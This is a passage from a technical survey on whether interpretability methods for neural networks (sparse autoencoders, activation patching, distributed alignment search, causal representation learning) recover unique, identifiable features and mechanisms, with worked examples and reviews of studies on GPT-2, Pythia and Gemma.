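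Dictionary size explains part of the remaining difference. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as the number of atoms grows, and their dictionaries were the largest. They also found less overlap when more atoms could be active at once, and Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same on GPT-2. Song and colleagues tried several settings for each type of autoencoder and reported the one with the highest consistency, so 0.80 is closer to what tuning can achieve than to what a typical user would get.

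The matching rule matters less. One-to-one matching prevents two atoms from sharing a partner, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues matched each atom to the nearest one in the other dictionary. When they tried both rules, the sets of matched atoms were almost identical. Paulo and Belrose also found little difference.

Studies disagree about which architecture is more consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than a standard autoencoder with a sparsity penalty, but Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Gerasimov and colleagues called an atom stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. With about 60 active atoms, 81% of the standard autoencoder's atoms were stable and 0.3% unstable, compared with 52% and 10% for TopK. But the standard autoencoder explained only 83% of the variance in the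 activations, while TopK explained 89%.

One possible reason for the conflict is that Song and colleagues' standard autoencoder had many rarely active atoms, which tend to match poorly but count as much in the average as any others. Song and colleagues also attribute the 30% figure to standard autoencoders, but Paulo and Belrose describe their autoencoders as TopK, so the figure does not support the view that TopK solves the problem.

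In the experiments on GPT-2, longer training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, so insufficient training cannot explain all of the instability.

### What the unstable atoms represent

Atoms that fail to reappear tend to be rarely active. Song and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.51 for the rarest atoms and 0.96 for the most frequent ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable atoms were active less than half as often as stable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable atoms often mentioned word fragments, while stable atoms more often corresponded to phrases or broader meanings. Removing unstable atoms also damaged reconstructions and next-token predictions less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable atoms.

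The unstable atoms of different runs still occupied similar regions of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run uses different coordinates for the same region, just as different pairs of directions can span the same plane. In the first section's terms, these features would be identifiable as a block but not individually.

They demonstrated the mechanism on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Across runs, autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, while an atom for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The 20 have the same ambiguity as the three atoms, on a larger scale, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

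The evidence for this explanation is weaker in GPT-2, where the unstable atoms had an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole space, so the region they share is far larger than a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises in this way.

### Feature splitting

The theorems for unknown dictionaries assume that we know roughly how many true features there are, but researchers choose the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary themselves. Paulo and Belrose recount earlier studies which found that a larger dictionary may replace one feature with several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. In a related problem called feature absorption, a general feature such as "starts with L" stays inactive on the word "lion" because a specific atom for "lion" activates instead.

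A sparsity penalty can itself lead an autoencoder to merge features that the network represents separately. Suppose a network represents "lion" as the sum of two perpendicular unit directions, one for animals and one for words that start with L. An autoencoder with an atom for each direction uses two active coefficients, and the penalty is 2. Adding a third atom halfway between them lets it use one coefficient, which reduces the penalty to 1.41. The larger dictionary's code for "lion" is sparser, but it no longer shows the two features that the network combined.

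Splitting is a different problem from dependence on the seed, because every run could split a feature in the same way. But a larger dictionary allows more ways to split, which may be one reason overlap between runs falls as the dictionary grows. Paulo and Belrose found no evidence of absorption in their autoencoders, though they doubt that the available test works well on feedforward layers. *C²R* proposes a training penalty on atoms that point in similar directions and are active together, and reports less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction.

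### Tests with known features

On artificial data, where the true features are known, researchers can compare an autoencoder's stability with how well it recovers those features. The simplest test by Song and colleagues used 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. They gave the autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features. The average cosine similarity between true and learned atoms was 0.97 for a TopK autoencoder and 0.63 for a standard one.

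TopK did much worse in a larger test by Nelson and colleagues, with 4,096 features in 768 dimensions. Separate runs had an average cosine of only 0.61 and shared few active atoms. The data included negative coefficients, and a TopK autoencoder that allows only positive ones needs two opposite atoms to represent one feature. Allowing negative coefficients raised the average cosine to 0.94, and iSAE-ME reached 0.999. However, iSAE-ME was less stable than TopK on real activations, so its success on artificial data did not predict its stability on real data.

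Song and colleagues also gave autoencoders the wrong dictionary size, with eight features active at a time:

| True features | Learned atoms | Average cosine with the truth | Average cosine between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

A dictionary that is too small misses most of the features and also varies between runs. More surprisingly, the learned dictionaries in the first row were close to the true features but not to each other. The comparison with the true features uses only the best 80 of the 160 atoms, while the comparison between runs also includes the 80 surplus atoms, and nothing makes those match from run to run.

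### Stable features and true features

Song and colleagues recommend checking consistency between runs when the learned features can't be compared with the true ones. Their example with 160 atoms shows that a dictionary can be inconsistent between runs even when it contains the true features. Consistency is necessary only if we want every atom in the dictionary to be a true feature.

In that case, we can use the disagreement between two dictionaries to calculate a minimum error for at least one of them. If two atoms are both within an angle θ of the same true feature, they are within 2θ of each other. Two matched atoms with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, so at least one of them must be at least about 23 degrees from the feature they should both represent.

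Checking for agreement between runs can at least rule out some false findings. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a random GPT-2, the share of stable atoms fell sharply, even though automatic description scores could stay high, as they had in earlier experiments on random transformers. But both this study and Paulo and Belrose's changed only the starting weights and kept the data and their order the same, so any error caused by the data or the training objective can appear in every run.

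For example, suppose two perpendicular features are always active together with equal strength. An autoencoder can represent both with a single atom halfway between them. Every run may find that atom, in which case the runs would agree perfectly. The atom would also have a cosine of 0.71 with each true feature, enough to pass the usual cut-off of 0.7. Retraining on the same activations cannot separate the two features. We would need inputs in which only one is active, or an experiment that changes one of them inside the network.

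## Does activation patching supply the interventions the theorems require?

Interventions could separate two features that are always active together. Activation patching lets interpretability researchers change any number inside a network, but it doesn't supply the data that the theorems on interventions require. Those theorems require a change in a variable that nobody has identified yet, while a patch changes activations that the researcher has already chosen.

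### Known effects, unknown variables

The theorems assume that an event such as disconnecting the lamp's sensor changes only one mechanism. This rules out any coordinate system in which the event would change several. Activation patching involves no such assumption, so the result of a patch gives no reason to prefer one set of variables over another.

Suppose a network computes

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose a network's output is y = h₁ + h₂. We can also describe its activations by s = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and t = (h₁ − h₂)/√2, which gives y = √2 s. For an input with h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, the output is 4, and copying h₁ = 5 from another run raises it to 6. In the rotated description, the same patch raises s from 2.83 to 4.24 and t from 1.41 to 2.83, so the predicted output is also √2 × 4.24 = 6. The two descriptions predict the same output for every patch, even though h₁ and h₂ contribute equally to the output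 in the first and s alone determines it in the second.

We can't choose between the two descriptions by counting how many variables a patch changes. Patching h₁ changes one variable in the first description and two in the second, but raising h₁ and h₂ by the same amount changes two in the first and only s in the second. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out, patching individual neurons is just subspace patching along the neurons' axes.

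The same holds for any invertible map of a layer if we rewrite the rest of the network to match, just as scrambled latent variables can generate the same photographs. Sometimes one description is simpler. For example, if the network computes max(h₁, 0) + max(h₂, 0), the formula in terms of s and t is more complicated, but it is still correct. Preferring the neurons therefore requires assuming that simpler descriptions are closer to the truth.

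Patching is much more useful once we have chosen the variables by some other method. We can then set each variable and measure its effect on the others to learn the causal graph and the mechanisms for that set of variables.

### Prompts that differ in one concept

Researchers can also intervene on the input by writing two prompts that differ in one concept and comparing the activations. This is closer to the theorems' setting, because the researcher changes a cause of the text without knowing how the network represents it.

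Suppose a layer's activations are a linear mixture of two concepts, the subject's grammatical number and the tense. Changing "the cat" to "the cats" adds a vector g₁ to the activation, and changing "today" to "yesterday" adds g₂. Comparing the activations before and after each edit gives us these two directions, which together determine the coordinates up to scale. A rotated coordinate would generally respond to both kinds of edit. We also know which concept changed, which the theorems on paired photographs don't require.

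This works only under several assumptions:

- The edit changes nothing else that affects the activations. Replacing "the cat" with "the dogs" changes the animal as well as the number.
- Different pairs change different concepts. Two concepts that change together in every pair can be recovered only as a block.
- The layer still contains the concepts. If it has discarded the tense, g₂ is zero.
- For nonlinear mixtures, the concepts meet the conditions of the relevant theorem. The theorem by Locatello and colleagues assumes a smooth, invertible mixing function of continuous variables, which grammatical number is not.

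*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length work on deep learning theory, likewise says that patching is most informative when the two inputs differ in a controlled way, and warns that researchers may patch correlated variables together.

Even perfectly controlled pairs of prompts can produce activations that differ in more than one variable. A language model that reads "the cats" also computes something about the verb that should follow, so in a later layer the difference between the two activations can contain both the subject's number and the predicted form of the verb. Brehmer and colleagues allow one variable to affect another in this way, but they assume that each variable has its own noise, and a network's intermediate variables often have none. If the predicted verb form is always a function of the subject's number, no pair of prompts can change one independently of the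 other. A patch could do so, but only if we already knew which direction to patch.

### A misleading direction

Distributed alignment search (DAS) tries to learn the direction by using gradient descent to find a subspace where patching makes the network behave as if a chosen variable had changed. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a direction can pass this test without being the one the network normally uses.

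Their smallest example is a linear network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units, h = (x, 0, x), and computes the output 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit is disconnected because the output does not depend on it. The second is dormant because it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed. The third carries x to the output.

Suppose the input is 1 and we patch from a run where it is 5. The obvious patch copies h₃ and changes the output to 5. But patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and dormant units, also changes the output to 5, with hidden values (3, 2, 1). This patch uses the difference between the runs in the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one.

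A formula shows how many directions behave like this. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations and w the vector of output weights. Patching along a unit direction d changes the activation by (d·Δ)d and the output by

(d·w)(d·Δ)

Here Δ = (4, 0, 4) and w = (0, 2, 1), so replacing the whole activation changes the output by w·Δ = 4. Some single directions give the same change, and others give more:

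| Direction patched | Description | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | The unit that carries the signal | 4 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | The disconnected and dormant units | 4 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | The direction in which the input moves the activation | 4 |
| (0, 2, 1)/√5 | The direction that the output depends on | 4 |
| Halfway between the last two | The direction with the largest effect | 8.3 |

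The agreement between the third and fourth rows is general. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that when every pair of prompts moves the activation along one direction, patching along that direction has the same average effect as patching along the average direction that the output depends on. The result is exact for a linear network and a first-order approximation otherwise. Well-controlled pairs therefore don't remove the ambiguity.

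### The experiment on GPT-2 and the reply

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same problem in GPT-2 Small. They used indirect object identification, a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the name that has occurred only once. For example, "Anna and Tom met for lunch, and Tom passed the salt to" should be followed by "Anna". The two prompts in each pair differed only in the order of the two names at the start. They measured the percentage by which a patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, so 100% means no preference and higher values mean a preference for the wrong name.

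| Part patched | Feedforward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the next weight matrices ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Earlier work had found no significant role for this feedforward layer in the task, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. Yet patching a single direction within it had a large effect, most of which disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of that direction. They concluded that the patch had activated a dormant pathway. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same removal, and further experiments supported its role in the model's computation.

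They consider another explanation, that the layer contains two real representations of name order whose effects normally cancel. They find this implausible because their results suggest that nearly every feedforward layer between two communicating components would then contain such a pair.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about distributed representations. They also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the disputed direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they see as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a small shift can matter, since several components may contribute to one answer and three shifts of this size would reverse it.

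Wu and colleagues' main technical objection is that the test for illusions also rejects the obvious direction in the small network. Part of h₃ lies in the space that doesn't affect the output. When they remove that part, they get an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains. But this figure depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues rescaled it to unit length. This removes the loss, rather than increasing it as Wu and colleagues believe, because the rescaled vector is the fourth direction in the table for the small network, and patching along it gives 5.

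This correction doesn't fix the test in the small network, because the misleading direction has the same rescaled part and passes too. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the obvious direction. Neither version of the test can pick out h₃. The test is less trivial in GPT-2, where the feedforward layer's output depends on up to 768 dimensions rather than one.

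Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction in the small network is artificial. If we rotate the hidden units, the misleading direction takes the place of h₃, just as s and t can replace h₁ and h₂. They argue that GPT-2 is different because a similar rotation would have to mix activations from separate components, such as a feedforward layer and the residual stream. Their conclusion therefore relies on the assumption that a network's variables don't cross the boundaries between its components, which is reasonable but can't be established by patching.

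Tanyel and Ayvaz explain why DAS tends to find directions with exaggerated effects. The effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up, to first order, to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect, and it need not isolate a concept more cleanly to do so. The usual training objective rewards larger effects, so it favours such parts. In one example, patching a learned direction in a small Qwen model moved the answer to a sentiment question three times as far as replacing the whole activation. Across fourteen models, training DAS just before the output to match the whole activation's effect removed most of the excess there.

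They recommend comparing the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. In the GPT-2 experiment, patching the direction had the larger effect in both places, by 55 percentage points in the feedforward layer and 17 in the residual stream. A larger effect is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show that the direction plays no part in the normal computation.

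### Counting explanations of a small network

The dispute concerns a few directions in a large model, but in a small enough network, researchers can check every candidate. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that compute simple logical functions. One network, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

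They tested two strategies. The first starts with a circuit, a part of the network that does the task on its own, and then assigns a logic gate to each neuron. The second starts with an algorithm and looks for groups of neurons that hold its intermediate values. It tests these groups by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

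| Searched for | Condition | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | No errors on XOR when run alone | 85 |
| Logic gates for the neurons in a circuit | Each neuron's activations are consistent with its gate | 536 per circuit on average, 45,543 in total |
| Algorithms, with two candidates tested | Perfect interchange intervention accuracy | Both |
| Places where those algorithms could be | The same, without counting redundant versions of one mapping | 159 |

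All 159 mappings in the last two rows predicted the results of the patches perfectly, but they differed on which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. The medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The true numbers may be higher, because the search covered only circuits that left out at least about 30% of the network.

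The problem may be less severe for tasks other than XOR. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so an explanation has to be correct in only a few cases. Networks that computed several functions at once had fewer explanations per function, though the decline was no longer significant beyond four functions. A search of the last few layers of a larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, also found 3,209 valid circuits.

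The counts also don't measure how different the explanations are. Méloux and colleagues treated swapping 0 and 1 as harmless, but they counted the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. Someone who only wants to know the algorithm could treat those as equivalent, but the answer still wouldn't be unique, since both candidate algorithms passed.

They suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the aim is to predict or control a network. They compare the search for one to causal representation learning, where identifiability may require strong and perhaps unrealistic constraints.

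### Any algorithm in any network

Méloux and colleagues assigned an algorithm's variables to groups of neurons. DAS is more flexible because it can rotate a layer's activations first. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if we allow any invertible map from a layer's activations to new variables. We patch the new variables, then apply the inverse map to get back to activations.

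They prove that, under five assumptions, some such map aligns any algorithm for a task perfectly with any network:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to arrange the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

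Under the second assumption, every layer retains all information about the input, so an unrestricted map can produce the algorithm's intermediate values even if the network never computes them. After a patch, the inverse map only has to return some activation that leads to the right output, and the third assumption ensures that one exists. The result resembles Hyvärinen and Pajunen's theorem on nonlinear mixtures, where unrestricted functions also allow too many solutions. Sutter and colleagues compare their construction to extreme overfitting because it needs perfect information about the network and its activations.

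The theorem doesn't establish whether such a map can be learned from data. Experiments tested this with three kinds of map: one that used the neurons as they are, one that rotated or reflected the layer's activations, and an invertible neural network. The first task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors were both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, two of three candidate algorithms fitted the early layers better than the third, which suggested where the network computed the comparisons. With nonlinear maps, they fitted almost perfectly in every layer, so the fit no longer indicated where the comparisons were computed. The most flexible map also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

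The third algorithm, which copies the first vector and then computes the answer in one step, stayed near 50% with all the maps. Further experiments suggested that the invertible network wasn't powerful enough, so a particular map can achieve less than a theorem about all possible maps implies.

They then tested indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps perfectly aligned an algorithm for it with randomly initialised models of every size. Randomly initialised models can't solve the task, so these experiments go beyond the theorem's assumptions. The results also show that perfect accuracy under patching can come from the map rather than the model.

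In the largest model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. This is the paper's best empirical argument for restricting the maps. However, Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the preference for linear maps formally, and linear maps sometimes did better than the model itself. They recommend linear maps if there is independent reason to believe the network represents the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

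The nonlinear map failed on test sentences whose names didn't occur in training, so it had not learned a general relation between activations and name order. Requiring maps to work on new names would have ruled out this map without requiring linearity.

Neither restriction makes the variables unique. The rotation from h₁ and h₂ to s and t is linear and works for every input, and Makelov and colleagues found their misleading direction with a linear method.

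### When two explanations count as the same

Identifiability theorems usually specify which differences between solutions are harmless. Interpretability has lacked an agreed rule of this kind for algorithms. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They define equivalence precisely using the distance between the sets of networks that implement each interpretation, so interpretations can also be approximately equivalent.

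Nobody can list all the networks that implement an algorithm, so they use an approximate test:

1. Take two models and create a variant of each by changing components that don't affect the task.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn one model's activations into another's.
3. Check whether each model is closer to its own variant than to the other model.
4. Repeat this with new variants. If the models share an interpretation, their own variants should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If they are always closer, the score is 0.

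The test doesn't require knowing either model's algorithm. Sun and Toneva first tried it on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and created 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm scored only 0.01.

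On indirect object identification, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier circuit analyses, which found that the families use different circuits.

Sun and Toneva also prove that the similarity of two models' activations gives upper and lower bounds on the distance between their interpretations. The upper bound is loose for very abstract interpretations, because many dissimilar networks can implement them.

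To run the test, we need a circuit that specifies which components don't matter, and Méloux and colleagues found that many circuits may qualify. Differences that a linear map can remove also don't affect the result, so h₁ and h₂ would be equivalent to s and t under this test. This is appropriate for asking whether two models use the same algorithm, but we can't use the test to determine which directions in either model are the features.

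### Which theorems transfer

The impossibility results transfer most easily, because they need no special data. For positive results, we have to check whether patches or pairs of prompts meet the theorem's assumptions:

| Theorems | Do they apply to a trained network? |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted nonlinear functions allow false solutions | Yes, in a similar form. Sutter and colleagues prove the counterpart for alignment maps |
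| Equal predictions determine the last hidden layer up to a linear map | Yes, if the models meet the diversity condition. Patching isn't needed |
| Pairs with few changes determine the latent variables | Possibly, for causes of the text that a layer retains and that researchers can edit separately. Not for variables the network computes from them without independent variation |
| One or two interventions per latent variable determine the variables | Not from patches alone, because we don't know that a patch changes one latent variable |
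| Interventions determine the graph | Patching makes these theorems largely unnecessary once we have chosen the variables |
| Actions that affect few latent variables separate them | Possibly, if we use patches in earlier layers as the actions |

Patching comes closest to the way the theorems use interventions when we patch one attention head at a time and record how the activations change several layers later. As in a gene perturbation experiment, we know which head we changed but not which later variables responded. If each head affects only a few variables, and different heads affect different ones, the results of Lachapelle and colleagues suggest how to separate the variables.

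Those results also assume that the variables don't affect one another within a time step and that their distributions vary in enough ways. A network's deterministic variables may not satisfy these conditions. We also can't confirm the sparsity just by counting the coordinates that respond to each patch, because the count depends on the coordinates we choose.

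## What happened when identifiability methods were applied to language models?

Most identifiability theorems need data that patching doesn't supply, but researchers can collect other data from a language model by selecting texts that express a concept, pairing texts that differ, or recording activations token by token. Several groups have proved theorems for such data and tried the resulting methods on real models. Most of the theorems assume that activations are a linear function of the concepts, which removes the hardest part of the problem, not knowing the shape of the mixing function.

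### Learning only the concepts of interest

In the worst case, the theorems on interventions need at least one environment per latent variable, and text may have thousands of latent variables. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) reduced the number of environments needed by trying to recover only a few chosen concepts.

In their definition, an atomic concept is a direction v in the space of latent variables z, and its value for an observation is the dot product v·z. Observations with the same value lie in an affine subspace of the latent space, a flat slice that need not pass through the origin. For example, all photographs with a lamp brightness of 5 lie in one slice. The mixing function can be any differentiable function that maps different latent values to different observations.

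The learner gets a base dataset and several datasets selected from it, each for particular values of one or more concepts. The selection is imprecise, so a dataset selected for the value b has the density

p_b(z) ∝ p(z) exp(−(v·z − b)²/2σ²)

Suppose σ = 1, and we select one set of photographs with brightness u near 1 and another with u near 2. Their log densities relative to the base dataset are −(u − 1)²/2 and −(u − 2)²/2, plus constants. The first is the same at u = 0 and u = 2, but subtracting it from the second leaves u plus a constant, however complicated the mixing function is. Two selected datasets and the base dataset are therefore enough for one concept.

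For n concepts, the theorem needs n + 1 selected datasets plus the base dataset, so five concepts need seven datasets, even if there are 1,000 latent variables. For any two concepts, some selection must depend on the first but not the second, and the selected values must vary enough. Under these conditions, the learner can recover the concepts' values up to order, scale and a shift without knowing which concepts guided each selection.

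This saving requires each dataset to differ from the base dataset only in the chosen concepts. If the cheerful sentences come from advertisements and the base dataset from newspapers, the two datasets differ in topic as well as mood.

In simulations with two to four concepts among three to eight latent variables, the learned values had an R² of 0.94 to 0.99 with the true ones. Rajendran and colleagues then studied truthfulness in LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, assuming that training had already made the representation linear in this concept. They started from an existing technique that averages the differences between the activations for true and false answers to the same questions, then adds this average to the activations while the model answers.

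Averaging makes sense in their framework because differences with no systematic connection to truth should cancel. But if true answers tend to be longer, the average also contains a direction for length. The researchers' own version gives more weight to pairs that resemble the current question.

On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the unmodified model chose the right answer 25.7% of the time. The plain average raised this to 28.8% and the weighted average to 29.5%. The weighted average also changed the model's other predictions more, with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.41, compared with 0.27 for the plain average. The theorem had little to do with this result, since the experiment used only one concept and none of the selected datasets that the theorem requires.

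### Training on differences between texts

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, use unlabelled pairs of texts that differ in several concepts. Let c be the concepts behind a text and a the activation at its last token, after the final layer. They assume that a = Ac for some fixed matrix A. If a second text has concepts c̃ and activation ã, the difference is

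Δ = ã − a = A(c̃ − c)

Any concept that both texts share drops out. A sparse shift autoencoder encodes Δ with an affine map r, rebuilds it with an affine map q, and minimises

E‖Δ − q(r(Δ))‖² subject to E‖r(Δ)‖₀ ≤ β

where ‖·‖₀ counts the nonzero coefficients and β limits their average number. In practice, the researchers limit the sum of absolute values instead. There can be more concepts than activation dimensions, provided that the concepts that vary within pairs do not outnumber the dimensions.

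Perfect reconstruction determines the changes in the concepts up to an invertible linear map, if the changes in the data are varied enough. The limit on nonzero coefficients then has to rule out blends of concepts. Suppose only sentiment and topic vary, with a third of the pairs differing in sentiment alone, a third in topic alone and a third in both. In the true coordinates, the average number of changes per pair is 4/3. If we use the sum and difference of the two concepts instead, both coordinates change in nearly every pair and the average rises to about 2, so setting β = 4/3 excludes this blend.

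If sentiment and topic always change together, the true coordinates also average two changes, so we have to set β = 2, which the blended coordinates satisfy too. A learned vector that seems to change sentiment might then also change the topic, and we could not detect the mistake from the training data. The theorem therefore requires that, for each varying concept, every other varying concept changes in at least one pair where the first stays the same. Every pair may still differ in most of the concepts, and the concepts may be correlated. Under this and the theorem's other assumptions, the varying concepts are identifiable up to permutation and rescaling.

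The theorem also assumes that the sizes of the changes vary continuously. Suppose instead that sentiment and topic can each change only by 1 or −1, and that 80% of pairs change both, 10% change only sentiment and 10% change only topic. On average, a pair changes 1.8 of the true coordinates. The blended coordinates are the sum and difference of the two concepts, and when both concepts change, one of these stays at zero. A pair therefore changes only 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 blended coordinates on average, which makes the blend sparser than the true coordinates. Many concepts in language, such as tense, take only a few values, so this assumption may often fail.

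Joshi and colleagues tested the method on activations from Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters. They measured the average correlation between labelled concepts and the learned coordinates that matched them best:

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs, language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Word pairs, gender changes | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
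| Word pairs, up to two concepts change | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Word pairs, two correlated concepts, one changes at a time | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The word lists come closest to testing the theorem, because the researchers knew which concepts they had changed. In the last four rows, nobody knows how many concepts vary, and the score covers only the labelled ones. The advantage over ordinary SAEs on refusal and the biographies is also much smaller than the variation between runs.

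The researchers also used the learned vectors for steering. A vector for switching from English to French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects, while vectors from ordinary SAEs transferred no better than simple baselines. Methods with higher correlation scores generally steered more accurately. But when the researchers gave the autoencoder more coordinates than there were varying concepts, the correlation score fell substantially and steering accuracy rose. The experiments on Gemma 2 and Pythia used as many coordinates as the activation has dimensions, whereas the theorem assumes exactly one per varying concept.

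All of these experiments used pairs from lists or benchmarks designed to contrast particular concepts. Joshi and colleagues suggest that any two prompts from a dataset could be paired instead. That would make data easy to collect, but random prompts differ in so many ways that the varying concepts might outnumber the activation's dimensions, in which case the theorem would not apply.

### Relations between concepts across a text

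Ordinary SAEs and sparse shift autoencoders don't model how concepts influence one another. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, add two kinds of influence to a linear model. The activation at token t is a linear function of the concepts zₜ, which follow

zₜ = Σ_τ B_τ zₜ₋τ + M zₜ + εₜ

The matrix B_τ contains the influence of concepts from τ tokens earlier. M contains influences among concepts at the same token, which must not form a cycle, and ε is independent noise. Several theorems described earlier exclude influences within a time step, so including M is an extension.

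The identifiability result adapts a theorem for nonlinear time series. It requires sparse connections, enough variation in how the past affects the present, and a learned model with as few connections as possible. Roughly, no neighbour of a concept in the graph can be connected to all of that concept's other neighbours. The concepts are then identifiable up to permutation and rescaling. If connected concepts also have different causes in the past, the causal graph is identifiable too.

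The model is linear mainly to save computation. Nonlinear methods for such data have to calculate a Jacobian at every training step. In tests by Song and colleagues, one of these methods ran out of memory above 200 dimensions and another couldn't handle more than 16. In a linear model, the matrices B and M already contain the Jacobian. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus penalties on the absolute values of the noise and of the entries in B and M. On simulated data with 128 to 1,024 dimensions, the average correlation between the recovered variables and the true ones stayed at about 0.9.

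For language models, the researchers looked for relations that certain kinds of text should contain, such as "appeals" often preceding "affirmed" in US legal documents. They took the strongest relation specific to legal text and divided its coefficient by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. Their method scored 19.95, compared with 0.54 for an ordinary SAE followed by a regression. The scores were 8.63 and 0.94 for XML code, and 2.66 and 0.74 for emails. These scores exaggerate the difference between the methods if the penalty on B shrinks most of the other coefficients towards zero, which reduces the standard deviation.

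They also trained the method on 50 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M. One result was that adjectives of nationality influence the nouns that follow, with a coefficient of 0.81. Such results are plausible, but they may reflect patterns in the text rather than influences between features inside the network. Changing the first feature and measuring the second would test this more directly. The theorem also assumes an invertible mixing function, which allows at most 768 concepts in this model, but most of the published examples come from a version of the method with 3,072.

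On a standard set of SAE benchmarks, the method performed about as well as ordinary SAEs. A classifier limited to a few features scored 0.714 with features from a TopK autoencoder and 0.674 with features from the new method. Automatic descriptions fit the new method's features slightly better, scoring 0.688 compared with 0.682. The researchers had expected similar results because these benchmarks don't measure relations between concepts.

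### The parts of a story

Chen, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*, present a method called CREATOR, which recovers causally related variables from several environments without requiring each environment to change only one variable. It assumes linear causal relations, linear mixing and noise that is non-Gaussian for all but at most one variable. It works in three steps:

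1. Find a direction that is independent, in every environment, of whatever remains after subtracting its linear effect. This gives a variable without causes. Remove its influence and repeat, which puts the variables in causal order.
2. Compare how the coefficients vary across environments, and delete connections that this variation doesn't support.
3. Use the resulting graph to separate the variables as far as possible.

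The theorem requires at least as many environments as variables. It recovers the whole graph, but a variable may remain mixed with any direct causes that also affect everything it affects.

The researchers applied CREATOR to stories that other language models had written in three styles (news, fairy tales and plain text), which served as the environments. The hidden variables were a story's background, condition and ending. By common sense, the background should affect the condition and the ending, and the condition should affect the ending. For this graph, the theorem guarantees that the background can be recovered by itself, but the condition may remain mixed with the background, and the ending with both.

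CREATOR used the last hidden states that six language models produced for the stories. It recovered the expected graph for three models, and 15 of the 18 connections overall. An earlier method, LiNGCReL, recovered the graph for one model, and eight connections overall.

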